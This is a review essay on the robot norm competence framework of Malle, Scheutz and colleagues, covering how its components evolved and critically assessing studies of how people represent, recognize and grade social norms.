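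In 2015 Malle and Scheutz separated vocabulary from norms, which made five components. They drew them as a stack, "ordered tentatively", with prerequisites at the bottom. From bottom to top, the components were norms, vocabulary, moral cognition and affect, moral decision making and action, and moral communication. They suggest that norms come first because judgments, decisions and conversations count as moral only if they rely on norms. A designer therefore has to build the network of norms before the other capacities can fully develop, although people would mostly notice the network through those capacities, for instance when the robot objects to a violation.

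Malle (2015), in *Integrating robot ethics and machine morality*, kept the five elements but listed vocabulary before norms, so the order of the two lowest elements was evidently not settled. Both papers hold that an agent uses its vocabulary to represent norms, which does seem to put vocabulary first. But Malle also allows that some rudimentary moral capacities, such as recognizing typical cases of helpful and antisocial behavior, may work without language, and he restricts the need for a vocabulary to "morally competent adults".

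Malle also wrote that the five elements presuppose language, perception, causal reasoning, self-monitoring and "advanced learning", but he lacked the space to examine their dependencies. So in 2015 learning was not a separate element on the list because Malle treated it as a prerequisite for all five.

A narrower project was already under way. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, published in 2017, dates back to a 2015 robot ethics conference. The paper uses the term "norm capacity" for the four abilities a robot needs, from learning norms to applying them. The narrower idea is therefore about as old as the list of five elements, and the group worked with both for several years.

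Both were still in use in 2019. In *Learning How to Behave*, a chapter for a German handbook of machine ethics, Malle and Scheutz sorted the five elements into two constituents (norms and vocabulary) and three activities (judgment, action and communication). In the same year, Malle and colleagues published the requirements for norm competence, in which they left out the five elements. They asked how people "represent, learn, activate, update, and deploy norms", and then worked through the properties of human norms and what each would require of a machine.

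Side by side, the versions differ as follows:

| Text | Parts | Learning | Affect | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, conference paper, 2014 | Norms with their language; cognition and affect; decision and action; communication | Not a part | With cognition | With norms |
| Scheutz and Malle, 2014 | Moral core; judgment and reasoning; affect; planning and decision; communication | Not a part | Beside judgment, but distinct | In the moral core |
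| Malle's interview with Stacey, 2014 | Knowing norms; guiding behavior by them; evaluating others' violations; vocabulary | A research question | Absent | The means of communication |
| Scheutz in the Tufts announcement, 2014 | Learn; reason with; act upon; talk about | A part, named first | Absent | Not separate |
| Malle and Scheutz, 2015 | Norms; vocabulary; cognition and affect; decision and action; communication | Under norms, as updating | With cognition | Separate, second |
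| Malle, 2015 | The same five, vocabulary first | Under norms, as acquisition | With cognition | Separate, first |
| Malle and Scheutz, handbook chapter, 2019 | Constituents: norms, vocabulary. Activities: judgment, action, communication | Needed for acquiring and updating norms | Not named | A constituent, mainly for communication |
| Malle and colleagues, 2019 | Representing, learning, activating, updating and deploying norms | A main topic | Absent | Only as terms for degrees of demand |

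### Learning becomes a component

In the interview, "How are norms acquired and represented?" was a question for Malle's laboratory to study in people. By the time of the 2015 papers, norm acquisition and representation had become a property of the norm system. People keep updating their norms, so a robot that adjusted its rules to a new setting would look more competent.

Malle's article of that year already gives the reason for putting more weight on learning. He thought it pointless to program a full network of norms into a robot in advance, because there are too many norms, they depend too much on context, the network needs adjusting whenever norms conflict, and new tasks bring new norms. He concluded that such robots would be "raised, not programmed", perhaps even alongside children, though he still expected designers to supply some guiding norms at the start. The handbook chapter repeats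 the argument and calls for new learning algorithms.

By 2019 Malle and colleagues were calling norm acquisition the greatest challenge in designing a norm-competent agent. They had also found a reason to separate learning from representation. Most of the learning methods they reviewed teach a machine how to behave without giving it any representation of a norm. Such a machine can identify the best action in a context, but not whether that action is best because of a norm, a habit or physical convenience. It also can't recognize that two norms conflict, or explain to a surprised person how it resolved the conflict. In the library, it might learn to leave the building when its phone rings without being able to explain why. This is the best argument in any of these papers for listing representation first, because it makes reasoning and communication depend on representation.

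### Judgment shrinks and affect disappears

"Reasoning" roughly took the place of "moral cognition and affect" in the list, but the content changed. In the papers of 2014 and 2015, moral cognition was mostly about other people's conduct. It meant noticing that somebody had broken a norm and deciding how much to blame them. An agent's own dilemmas, like Rob's, came under decision making. The reasoning in the 2019 requirements is almost entirely about the agent's own conduct. A norm-competent agent has to check its goals against the norms of the context and, when norms conflict, find the action that violates them least. It pays attention to disapproval as evidence of a norm, but it isn't required to disapprove of anyone.

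Reasoning in the five-part list draws on two older components, judgment and decision making, but leaves out much of judgment. A library robot could have all five components, as defined in 2019, without ever judging a reader who shouts into his phone.

The case for including affect was weak even while the word was in a component's title. Malle and Scheutz wrote in 2015 that people can make moral judgments without much affect, and that no compelling evidence showed affect was necessary for such judgments. A robot's lack of feeling would matter little to its verdict if the robot were sensitive to the right information, such as how severe a violation was and whether the person intended it. The year before, Scheutz and Malle had given a different reason for including affect, which was that a model of human emotional responses could help a robot predict what people expect and how they will act.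 This reason supports having a robot understand anger and resentment, which it could do without feeling either.

The remaining role for affect shifted toward communication, and the two papers of 2015 differ on whether a robot should express emotion when it criticizes someone. According to Malle and Scheutz, a robot that coldly announces that a man deserves a significant amount of blame for hitting a child could upset the people around it, who expect criticism to come with concern or outrage. Malle, writing alone, saw an advantage in leaving the anger out, because a robot on patrol with a police officer could quietly point out a looming violation without making the officer defensive. Both could be true, since one case is about a past offense discussed with a third party and the other is a private warning before the act. But then a robot needs to know when to sound angry, and communication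 is the only component on any of the lists where that ability naturally fits.

The handbook chapter calls the activity simply "moral judgment". The requirements paper covers a different subject, the cognitive properties of norms in individual agents. Judgment and affect have no role in that subject, and the paper doesn't argue against either.

### Vocabulary moves toward speech

In the 2015 version of the framework, an agent needed vocabulary to represent norms, to use them in judgments and decisions, and to communicate about them. In the handbook chapter, Malle and Scheutz say that vocabulary is needed "primarily for moral communication", meaning to express judgments of other people and to explain the agent's own violations, whereas norm representations are a prerequisite for all three activities. The chapter still lists vocabulary alongside norms as a constituent of competence, but its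 account no longer makes the two equally basic.

The change makes sense if norms can exist in some form other than words. Malle thought norms might resemble goals with information about other people's expectations attached, or they might be part of the network of meanings that children build as they learn to talk, so that hearing the word for an object or seeing the object brings to mind what one may do with it. The closer norms are to the second possibility, the harder it is to treat vocabulary as a tool for speech alone. None of the 2019 texts settles the question. The five-part list leaves it out, because it has no separate item for vocabulary and includes words under communication, where Malle had put them in his interview.

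### Where the five words come from

The list of five components of norm competence (representation, learning, reasoning, action and communication) is a later summary of these texts, none of which contains it. The closest earlier versions are two remarks from 2014. In one, Malle expected to find the processes of "perception, norm representation, learning, decision-making, and communication" behind moral competence. This includes three of the five components in almost the same words, but adds perception and has decision-making in place of reasoning and action. The other remark, by Scheutz, uses four verbs that supply reasoning and action. Putting Malle's "norm representation" before those verbs gives the current list in its current order.

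The list is a fair but uneven summary of the 2019 requirements. They give ample support for representation and learning, and they include reasoning and action in the form of conflict resolution and planning. They cover communication much less. The paper's introduction includes "communication skills" among the demands, but no section on them follows. The robot asks for clarification when a goal is not among its duties, asks local people about their norms as a traveler would, and requests advice. Most of the framework's material on justifying, apologizing and criticizing comes from the older papers on moral competence.

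Perception dropped off the list along the way, although Malle and colleagues say that recognizing a context puts "enormous demands" on it. A robot needs perception for everything it does, including avoiding walls, but that can't be the whole reason for the omission, because the same reasoning would exclude learning and action, which are both components.

### An older model of norms in the mind

Psychology already had a model with some of the same parts. In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2006), the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich observed that every known society has norms, that their content varies enormously, and that children reliably pick up the local ones. From this, they proposed that people have innate mechanisms for dealing with norms.

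An acquisition mechanism identifies behavior that indicates a norm, infers the rule and passes it to an implementation mechanism, which keeps the rules in a database and detects violations. The implementation mechanism also motivates people to comply with the rules and to punish those who break them. Sripada and Stich called both motivations intrinsic, meaning that people want to follow the rule and see violators punished as ends in themselves, not only for some further benefit.

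| Component of norm competence | Closest part of Sripada and Stich's model |
|---|---|
| Representation | Norm database |
| Learning | Acquisition mechanism |
| Reasoning | Detection of violations, in part |
| Action | Motivation to comply |
| Communication | None |
| None | Motivation to punish |

Sripada and Stich's model includes some communication, since scolding is a kind of punishment, but it has no place for an apology or for Rob explaining itself to the supervisor. Malle includes communication because he thinks judgment and decision making are not enough for people to regulate one another's behavior, which he considers morality's most important social function. In Sripada and Stich's model, punishment serves that function. Communication has an obvious advantage for a robot, since hardly anyone wants a care robot that punishes people.

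The other big difference is that the framework has no component for the motivation to comply. According to Malle, a robot might not need one. People need empathy or self-control to overcome the tension between norms and their own desires, but designers can leave selfish desires out of a robot. In such a machine, he suggests, goals that conform to the norms "could perhaps stand in for norms after all".

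This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 definition of compliance. A robot whose goals merely happen to agree with the library's rules would not meet that definition. It would also be unlike Sripada and Stich's rule-follower, whose goal is to follow the rule as such. If the 2019 definition is right, goals can replace norms only when they remain linked in some way to what the community does and demands.

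There is little sign that the framework grew directly out of Sripada and Stich's older model. Malle and Scheutz cite that model once in 2015, with two other works, as part of the "limited research" behind their claims that norms are specific to contexts, open to updating and organized in hierarchies. The requirements paper does not cite it. The theories also differ, since Sripada and Stich posit mechanisms dedicated to norms, whereas Malle holds that moral cognition builds on the ordinary understanding of social events. They may overlap only because any creature that lives by local rules has to learn, store and use them.

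### What people have done with the list

Most later work has addressed a few components at a time. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (2016) names moral competence as a long-term goal and offers mechanisms for one part of it, reasoning about whether a situation is socially and morally proper. The paper extends the idea to self-driving cars, which would have to consider their own driving from other drivers' point of view. It lists computational complexity and managing the robot's memory of past episodes among the unsolved problems.

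*The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* (Scheutz, 2017) defined moral and ethical competence more narrowly than Scheutz had in 2014. The new definition covered the ability to judge situations by principles such as norms and values and to make sound decisions, but left out learning and talking. Scheutz wrote that no existing cognitive architecture had even rudimentary competence by this narrower standard. Yet in the handbook chapter two years later, he and Malle wrote that current robots had "at best rudimentary" moral competence. The difference is small, but it is a reminder that the group had no fixed threshold for saying that a component was present.

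The requirements paper was used most clearly in work on learning. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) takes up its call for norm competence and presents a system that learns norms from what people tell it. The system combines the evidence from different statements using Dempster-Shafer theory, which the Tufts group had also used. Learning from observation alone could mislead a machine, since cheating, as the paper notes, is common but few people would call it permissible. Here communication is a way for the robot to learn, which blurs the line between two of the components. Malle and Scheutz had mostly described communication from the robot to people, in which it explains itself or criticizes others.

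Other groups have arrived at similar lists. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) presents a control architecture intended to work on any robot and to let it "recognize, act upon, and learn" social norms while it interacts with people. Recognizing comes first, so perception, or something close to it, has the place it had in Malle's interview but does not have in the five components. The list does not include explaining norms.

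Researchers within the group have meanwhile reintroduced judgment of others. Arnold and Scheutz cite the requirements paper for the claim that people will expect robots to follow norms, and add that people might also expect a robot to sanction violations, to help coordinate work and movement in a shared space. This partly restores the old moral cognition component and Sripada and Stich's motivation to punish. The library robot would have to do something about the man on the phone, which goes beyond the original requirements.

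The most recent use of a similar term narrows the idea to learning. *NormGym* (2026) tests "normative competence" by placing a newcomer in an established community with a hidden norm that the newcomer has to work out. Its 50 norms, in four families, are deliberately arbitrary, so that an agent can't succeed by recalling familiar conventions. This design addresses nearly the opposite of Malle's worry in 2015 that nobody could put enough norms into a machine beforehand. A machine may already have learned the usual norms, in which case testing it on them wouldn't show whether it can learn a new one.

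*NormGym* also defines norms differently. It treats them as classifying behavior into permissible and impermissible, and as sustained by social responses to violations, whereas sanctions are deliberately left out of the 2019 definition. A newcomer might therefore fit in perfectly well, and earn a good score, just by no longer doing whatever draws a bad response. To have learned a norm by the requirements paper's standard, it would also have to represent the rule as something the community follows and demands.

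## How do people hold norms in mind?

Malle's group has probably collected more data about people on representation than on any of the other four components. The group claims that people store norms together with the contexts where they apply, that cues in a situation bring the relevant norms to mind, that norms differ in strength, and that the norms of a place form a network. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

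### Eight photographs

In 2021 Malle and colleagues reported a norm generation task, in which people looked at photographs of everyday public places and typed the norms that came to mind. The eight scenes were split into two sets, one with a vegetable harvest, a jogging path, a restaurant and a public restroom, and the other with a cave, a beach, a boardroom and a library. The researchers recruited 121 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analyzed the answers of 119.

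Each person saw the four scenes of one set, for up to 60 seconds each, and answered the same question about every scene. A third of the participants were asked "What are you supposed to do here?", and the rest were asked either what they were allowed to do or what they were not allowed to do. A sentence before each picture specified which role to imagine, because a waiter and a customer have different duties in the same room. Two coders then grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "be quiet" and "don't talk".

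People typed about six norms per scene, two-thirds of them in the first half-minute. They typed fewer prohibitions (5.0 on average) than prescriptions (6.4) or permissions (7.0), and they agreed less about prohibitions. Agreement on a norm is the share of people answering the same question about the same scene who typed that norm. Across the ten most common norms for each scene, it averaged 37 percent for prescriptions, 38 percent for permissions and 27 percent for prohibitions. For the top five prescriptions and permissions, it ranged from 30 to 75 percent, which is quite high for an open question. But only about 20 people answered each question about each scene, so 30 percent agreement means about six people.

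To measure context specificity, the researchers took the ten most common norms of each type for each scene, 80 per type in total, and counted how many appeared on only one scene's list. This was true of 87.5 percent of the prescriptions and 82.5 percent of the permissions, but only 48.8 percent of the prohibitions. The claim that norms belong to particular contexts therefore holds up well for prescriptions but rather poorly for prohibitions.

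In a replication that Malle and colleagues only summarize, 120 people per norm type had 30 seconds for each scene. The researchers asked what was "forbidden" instead of "not allowed", because the negation may take longer to process. People still produced fewer prohibitions, agreed less about them and repeated more of them across scenes. For prescriptions, using "should", "obligated" or "required" in the question made little difference.

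The replication also included two questions that were not about norms. When people typed what they would want to do in each place, their answers overlapped with the prescriptions but were clearly distinct from them. When they typed whatever came to mind, their answers were very different from the prescriptions. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most frequent prescriptions overlapped with any of the ten most frequent associations. Malle and colleagues conclude that the task elicits "genuine norm representations".

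This conclusion goes a little too far. People can also read "What are you supposed to do here?" as a question about what a place is for. In a sense, people are supposed to jog on a jogging path, but nobody demands it of someone who would rather walk, so jogging there isn't a norm by the group's own definition. Asking what is "required" should exclude such answers, and it is reassuring that this wording gave similar patterns. Still, the researchers did not ask how strongly anyone demands these actions or observe whether people perform them.

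In the 2019 requirements paper, Malle and colleagues give "prevalence rates" from 94 percent for the most common norm of a scene to 21 percent for the eighth. These appear to be the shares of participants who mentioned each norm, not of people who follow it. Nearly everyone in a library may keep their feet off the tables but not think to type that as a norm. Participants may also type norms that their community doesn't hold. In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil allow for "illusory" norms, which a person accepts although the community neither follows nor expects them, and typed answers can't distinguish these from real norms.

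### Where the 95 percent came from

In the 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues also give a higher figure for context specificity, reporting that 95 percent of the prescriptions people mentioned in "initial research" applied to only one context. Their example scenes, a boardroom and a jogging path, are both in the 2021 study, so the figure probably comes from an earlier analysis of the same experiment or from an earlier sample.

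Sarathy and colleagues described such an early version in 2017. It had 100 participants, counted only the seven most common answers for each scene, and treated "listening" and "listening to music" as different norms. Of the 56 permissions on those lists, five appeared in more than one scene, so 91 percent were unique, compared with 82.5 percent in 2021. Both choices raise the figure, because shorter lists have fewer chances to overlap and finer coding counts similar answers as different norms.

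The percentage of unique prescriptions also depends on the counting method. In the 2021 data, five prescriptions each appeared in two scenes, and the other 70 were unique to one scene. Those 70 make up 87.5 percent of the 80 entries, but 93 percent of the 75 different prescriptions. Malle and colleagues did not state their cut-off or counting method in 2019, so any of these choices could explain the gap.

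The word "applied" is a bigger problem than the number, because the task measured which norms people mentioned for only one scene. A norm can apply in a restaurant without being among the first things people type about restaurants, and the group's next experiment found that this is common.

### Recognizing a norm

If a scene brings its norms to mind, people should be quick to recognize them. Malle and colleagues recruited 360 people for a recognition task and analyzed the responses of 322, after removing those who did not finish, responded implausibly fast or slowly, or seemed to have misunderstood. With each picture, a person saw 14 actions one at a time and pressed a key to say whether the action was, for example, something they were supposed to do there. Seven were local actions, which people in the first study had often typed for that scene, and seven were nonlocal actions, which people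 had often typed for other scenes. For permissions in the library, Sarathy and colleagues list local actions such as reading, studying and being quiet, and nonlocal actions such as eating (from the beach), filling boxes (from the harvest) and washing hands (from the restroom).

| Norm type | "Yes" to local actions | "Yes" to nonlocal actions | Time for a local "yes" | Time for a nonlocal "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
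| Prescription | 95% | 51% | 1,087 ms | 1,330 ms |
| Permission | 98% | 65% | 1,095 ms | 1,318 ms |
| Prohibition | 83% | 68% | 1,522 ms | 1,374 ms |

People accepted local prescriptions about a quarter of a second faster than nonlocal ones. Malle and colleagues infer that the picture had already activated the local prescriptions, so people only had to match the action on the screen to something they had in mind. But people were slower to accept local prohibitions than nonlocal ones, and the researchers had no ready explanation for this reversal. It may be a fluke, because people were equally slow with both in a further replication with new scenes, which was still under way. The general slowness with prohibitions seems more robust. It fits the idea that people look up a prohibition only when they consider doing the thing it forbids.

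The speed advantage may have another explanation, though. A library makes people think of reading, whether or not they are thinking about norms. They might recognize "reading" quickly simply because they associate it with libraries, and respond slowly to local prohibitions because they seldom see forbidden actions there. The replication of the first study counts against this explanation because it showed that the norms people typed differ from free associations, but the recognition task had no such comparison. If people answered "Do people do this here?" just as quickly, the response times would reveal little about norms in particular.

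Malle and colleagues also considered whether people found prohibitions hard to tell apart only because many prohibitions apply in several places. They calculated d′, a measure of how well people distinguish two sets of items, where zero means they can't distinguish them at all. It was 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions, which they took to show that people really do have difficulty discriminating between prohibitions. But d′ counts every "yes" to a nonlocal action as a mistake. If an action is forbidden both on the beach and in the library, a person who says so is right, yet d′ still goes down. The low value could therefore still be due to prohibitions that apply in several places.

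People accepted 51 percent of the prescriptions taken from other scenes, which may be the most informative result in the table. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that true context specificity may be lower than the first study suggested. However, they had left out the most absurd combinations, such as checking out books in a public restroom, so people would have accepted fewer of a random selection. A robot that stored each prescription under only one context would miss many that apply.

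The eight scenes were also very different from each other, which makes uniqueness easier to find. One would expect eight kinds of eating place to share far more norms than a cave and a boardroom do, so specificity should be higher across the eight scenes than across the eating places. The paper gets this backwards, suggesting that it may have been lower.

Both studies have other limits. The researchers chose public places because norms there are more likely to be shared, but a care robot works mostly in people's homes. The participants were online workers, apparently in the United States, but the group treats norms as belonging to a community. It isn't clear that these workers form one, or that many of them had ever harvested vegetables for a living. Dangerous places might also bring more prohibitions to mind, as Malle and colleagues note. Typed answers can capture only norms that people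 can put into words, and someone may keep the right distance from strangers all their life without being able to state the rule.

### Does the sight of a library make people quieter?

In both tasks, people answered a direct question about norms. Showing that cues trigger norms also requires evidence from situations where nobody asks. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) studied littering in public places and argued that norms affect behavior when something focuses people's attention on them. In one of their studies, they put handbills in students' mailboxes and watched what the students did with them. Students dropped more handbills when the floor was already covered with them than when it was clean. They littered least when the floor was clean except for a mostly eaten piece of watermelon, which presumably reminded them that everybody else had kept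 the place clean.

In *The Silence of the Library* (2003), Aarts and Dijksterhuis went further and argued that a place can activate a norm without any conscious reminder. They first checked that students regard silence in libraries as a norm. Among 66 students, the belief that important people in their lives thought they should be silent (normative demand, in the group's terms) predicted how silent they said they were. The belief that most other people are silent (perceived prevalence) added nothing to the prediction, although the two beliefs were correlated.

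In the first experiment, 50 students looked at a picture for 30 seconds. Some saw a library and expected to visit it afterwards. Others saw the same library with no mention of a visit, and a third group saw an empty railway platform that they expected to visit. They all then decided, as fast as they could, whether strings of letters were real words. Students who expected to visit the library recognized words such as "quiet" and "whisper" in 524 milliseconds on average, compared with 568 for those who had only looked at the library and 578 for the railway group. The three groups did not differ reliably on other words.

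The second experiment measured behavior. After looking at the same pictures, 69 students read ten words aloud into a microphone, supposedly to help design communication systems. Those who expected to visit the library spoke at 83.2 decibels, while the other two groups spoke at 84.6 and 84.5. This gap of 1.3 to 1.4 decibels is less than half the difference between men and women in the same experiment.

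The third experiment tested table manners. The researchers measured how quickly 42 students linked a picture of an exclusive restaurant with words such as "well-mannered". A month later, the students saw a picture of either the restaurant or the railway station, which they again expected to visit, and then ate a crumbly biscuit in front of a hidden camera. Students who had seen the restaurant brushed crumbs from the table 1.8 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for the others. Within the restaurant group, students who had made the link faster cleaned up more (r = −0.65 between response time and cleaning). How often students had visited such restaurants made no difference, which suggests that people can pick up such an association without much practice.

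Malle and colleagues cite this work in 2019 for the claim that "the sight of a library triggers the 'be quiet' norm", but Aarts and Dijksterhuis found this effect only in students who expected to visit the library. Students who merely looked at it responded like those who had looked at a railway station. Aarts and Dijksterhuis think this makes sense, because somebody who passes a library on the way to the cafeteria has no reason to lower their voice. The finding may also help explain why pictures alone were enough in the later norm studies. Those participants had just read which role they were to play in the scene, which could have had the same effect as a goal.

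The evidence is not strong, however. The groups had roughly 15 to 25 students each, and the main statistical tests gave p-values just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Chance could produce one such result fairly easily, and three in a row are reassuring only if no other experiments failed.

An independent direct replication is hard to find. Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers (2003), in *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments*, ran two more experiments with a library picture and the goal of visiting the library to test whether the effect depends on how strongly a person tends to conform, but two of the three researchers had also run the original study. Joly, Stapel and Lindenberg (2008), in *Silence and Table Manners*, reported that the norms of libraries and restaurants become more relevant when people plan to go there and when there are traces of other people, such as a glass of wine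 on a table.

It would be unwise to rely on the 2008 studies, because Diederik Stapel, the second of their three authors, turned out to have faked data on a large scale. Popular Science's *Investigators Discover 50th Fake Study By Disgraced Dutch Psychologist* (2013) put his retractions at 50. The retracted papers include *Staff, miter, book, share* (Joly and Stapel, 2009), on whether Saint Nicholas's miter and staff prompt Dutch children to share. None of this shows that the 2008 studies were fraudulent or that his co-authors did anything wrong. Without those studies, though, the claim that a place activates its norms automatically rests mainly on one laboratory's small studies.

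### By whole context or by single feature

*Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* introduced two models of how places might activate norms, if they do, and Malle and colleagues described both again in 2019. In one, an agent collects features of its surroundings, such as the furniture, the time of day and who is present in what role, until one context is much more likely than the rest. That context then activates its whole set of norms.

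In the other model, each feature activates its own norms. A chair might activate a norm about sitting, someone else's phone a norm about leaving it alone, and a speaker a norm about listening. The agent never needs to conclude that it is in a lecture hall. Chairs, speakers and audiences usually occur together, so the norms they activate will usually be the right ones.

The two models would fail in different situations. If a library holds a party among the shelves one evening, a robot that has classified the place as a library will whisper to the guests. A robot that responds to features would notice the music and the drinks, but the books might still prompt it to whisper. The ringing phone from the library scene is harder for the feature model to explain, because the ban on talking comes from the phone and the library together, not from the phone alone. Once the model has to combine features,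 it begins to resemble the other one.

The responses to the photographs can't distinguish between the models, because each photograph shows a whole scene at once. Prescriptions were highly specific to their contexts, which slightly favors the whole-context model. Libraries, boardrooms and restaurants all have chairs and tables, so norms attached to those objects should recur across all three settings. But people may not have bothered to type anything as obvious as sitting on a chair. A better test would alter the photographs, for example by putting a restaurant table in a library, and see which restaurant norms people then list for the library. Neither model treats goals as special, although the evidence from Aarts and Dijksterhuis suggests that the other features may matter only when a person has a relevant goal.

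Malle and colleagues also suggest that the two processes could help each other. A few conspicuous objects might activate some norms, and because norms are fairly specific, those norms would narrow down the context. The agent could then look for other features typical of that context and expect the context's other norms to apply. This proposal seems the most plausible, but it depends on norms being specific, so it is likely to work better with prescriptions than with prohibitions.

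### From "frowned upon" to "forbidden"

Talking on the phone on a train is less strongly prohibited than pushing a passenger to the ground. *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (Malle, 2020) used language to test whether people share a sense of such degrees. Someone teaching a norm to a child or a visitor can signal its strength by calling a behavior "suggested" or "required". If such words are just loose synonyms, people should not agree on how to order them by strength.

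He ran four studies with participants from Mechanical Turk:

- In the first, people dragged 23 terms of prescription or of prohibition into order of strength. On average, an individual's order correlated 0.60 with the group's order for prescriptions and 0.76 for prohibitions.
- In the second, nearly 400 people rated smaller sets of terms from 1 to 10. The average ratings correlated 0.98 with the rankings from the first study. Terms that appeared in two different sets got almost the same rating in both, so the neighboring words hardly affected them.
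- In the third, people imagined joining a new community and judged how strongly it wanted an action when someone called it, say, "required" or "forbidden". They also rated words for permission. "Permitted" leaned slightly toward encouragement and "tolerated" slightly toward discouragement, with "discretionary" close to neutral.
- In the fourth, 190 people both ranked and rated eight terms. Malle kept the five on each side that were clearly distinct by both methods.

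The final terms, with their average strength on a scale from 1 to 11, were:

| Prescription | Strength | Prohibition | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |
| expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
| encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |

This is the best-supported of the claims about representation. The order held across four samples and two methods, and Malle could often replace one term with another of the same strength. He argues from this that the levels are psychologically real and do not merely reflect the meanings of particular words.

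The count of five levels partly reflects the size of the samples. Malle counted two terms as distinct when the 95 percent confidence intervals around their averages did not overlap. With more participants, the intervals would shrink and more terms would become distinct. The averages also hide differences between people. In each study, a few participants ordered the terms roughly backwards. Malle left them out when he built the scales, though he reports agreement both with and without them. Before any exclusions, a measure of how well one randomly chosen person's ratings match another's ranged from 0.35 to 0.69, so a robot that hears one librarian call something "unacceptable" would know less about the norm than the table suggests.

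The participants judged words, not norms. They agreed that "forbidden" is stronger than "frowned upon", but nobody asked them how strongly a library forbids phone calls. It is reasonable to infer that people have a similarly graded sense of norm strength, since it would be odd for a language to have such a finely ordered vocabulary otherwise. But this is still an inference, and so far it covers only English. Malle himself asks whether a term keeps its strength when people apply it to different acts, and whether "unacceptable" harm is always worse than "objectionable" harm.

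### Norms in symbols

The group has tried several ways of writing down what these experiments are about. The simplest is the formula in which a context makes an action obligatory, forbidden or permissible. Sarathy and colleagues extended it with an interval that shows how well the evidence supports the norm:

[α, β] :: C₁, …, Cₙ ⇒ (¬)D(A₁, …, Aₘ)

The interval comes from Dempster-Shafer theory. The lower number, α, is the weight of evidence that the norm holds, and 1 − β is the weight of evidence that it does not. Whatever lies between α and β is uncommitted. One of their examples is the norm that talking is forbidden in a library:

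[0.3, 0.6] :: in(library, X) ⇒ F action(X, talking)

A ban on talking in a library would have the interval [0.3, 0.6] if, out of ten equal units of evidence, three supported it, four counted against it and three didn't point either way. A librarian hushing somebody might support the ban, while people chatting at the checkout desk might count against it. The ban on yelling has the interval [0.9, 1] because it has strong support and nothing against it. A robot that had never seen a library would start from [0, 1] for everything, whereas perfectly balanced evidence would give [0.5, 0.5]. An ordinary probability of 0.5 could mean either. The group later used the answers from the recognition study to train an algorithm that learns such intervals.

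Sarathy and colleagues make a small slip in the text that goes with these examples. They describe the interval for a ban on talking as wide and the interval for an obligation to talk, [0, 0.3], as "tight", but both have a width of 0.3. The intervals differ in position, because the evidence is clearly against an obligation to talk and divided about a ban.

The interval [0.3, 0.6] describes how sure the agent is that a ban exists, and the formula does not represent how strict the ban would be. A visitor might be certain that whispering is slightly frowned upon, but quite uncertain whether taking photographs is strictly forbidden.

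Malle and colleagues added one in 2019. They also questioned the arrow. If it has its usual meaning in logic, a conditional is true whenever its first part is false, so "if X is in a library, X must sing" would be true of everybody outside a library. They suggested writing D(A, C) instead, where the operator relates an action directly to a context. They also doubted that a context is a long list of conditions that must all be met, because people recognize a library even when it lacks something most libraries have. An overall estimate of likelihood seems more realistic.

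In this version, D takes a value from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (prescribed). The paper also mentions a proposal to represent prevalence by adding a confidence interval around the value. This shortcut is questionable because it mixes prevalence with uncertainty. When a norm is dying out, an agent could know the demand for it very precisely, yet the low prevalence would make the estimate look uncertain. A newcomer who has met only two people is also uncertain, but because they have little evidence.

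### One scale for type and strength?

The scale from 0 to 1 represents both a norm's type and its strength, which the earlier notation kept apart or left out. The type depends on which side of 0.5 the norm falls, and the strength is its distance from 0.5. For example, if strength increases in equal steps on both sides, Malle's ratings convert to about 0.97 for "required", 0.72 for "suggested", 0.34 for "frowned upon" and 0.02 for "forbidden".

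Some of the evidence favors a single scale. Words for permission seem to connect the two sides, with "tolerated" closer to one and "permitted" closer to the other. A single number is also convenient for a planner that has to compare many options.

But the conversion makes assumptions that Malle did not test. Different people rated the prescriptions and the prohibitions on separate scales, which he joined afterwards. The data therefore don't show whether "called for" and "unacceptable", which both scored 7.31, are equally far from neutral. Malle also says it is unknown whether the steps between terms are equal.

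A single number can also hide disagreement. Suppose half the people in a community think guests must take their shoes off, and the other half think guests must keep them on. The average for taking them off is 0.5, the same as for an action that nobody cares about. A robot would conclude that either choice is acceptable, and would offend half its hosts. An interval around the number could show the disagreement, but not if the interval already represents prevalence.

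The recognition study suggests a further reason for keeping type and strength separate. People seem to handle prohibitions differently from prescriptions, even though a ban on talking and a duty not to talk are logically the same. They think of fewer prohibitions and take longer to recognize them, and more of the prohibitions are shared between places. On a single scale, the two types differ only in position. In 2020, Malle mentioned the alternative of keeping the main operators and giving each a strength parameter. "Forbidden, strength 0.9" takes barely more space than "0.05", and it fits these results better. A single scale is adequate for comparing the demands on an action once the agent knows them, but it is less convincing as a description of how people store norms.

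### Is there a network?

In 2019 Malle and colleagues proposed that norms form a network in the mind. Each node would be an instruction with its strength, and a link between two nodes would represent the probability that both come to mind in the same context. The most common or important norms of a place would form a core, with the others around it. The researchers expected the network to be a "small world", with many tight clusters and only a few steps between any two. Networks of word meanings also have this structure, but the researchers expected norms to cluster even more.

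The evidence consists mostly of a drawing and a correlation. The drawing shows the prescriptions that people typed for the library, with bigger circles for those that more people mentioned. The correlation comes from the generation study, where people tended to type the more widely shared norms earlier (r = −0.26). This correlation is weak, accounting for about 7 percent of the variation, and a plain list for each scene, with the most familiar items at the top, would also produce it. Malle and colleagues stated in 2021 that they had no direct evidence of how norm representations are organized, apart from this correlation.

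The same study raises a difficulty for the small-world idea. Clusters need shared norms to connect them, but only five of the common prescriptions appeared in two scenes. Joining eight scenes into one network takes at least seven links, so the prescriptions on these lists would form at least three separate groups. Less common norms might supply the missing links, or prohibitions might, since people repeat them across scenes much more often. Eight deliberately different scenes are also a small sample of a person's life. Still, the more specific norms are to their contexts, the fewer shared norms there are to connect the clusters.

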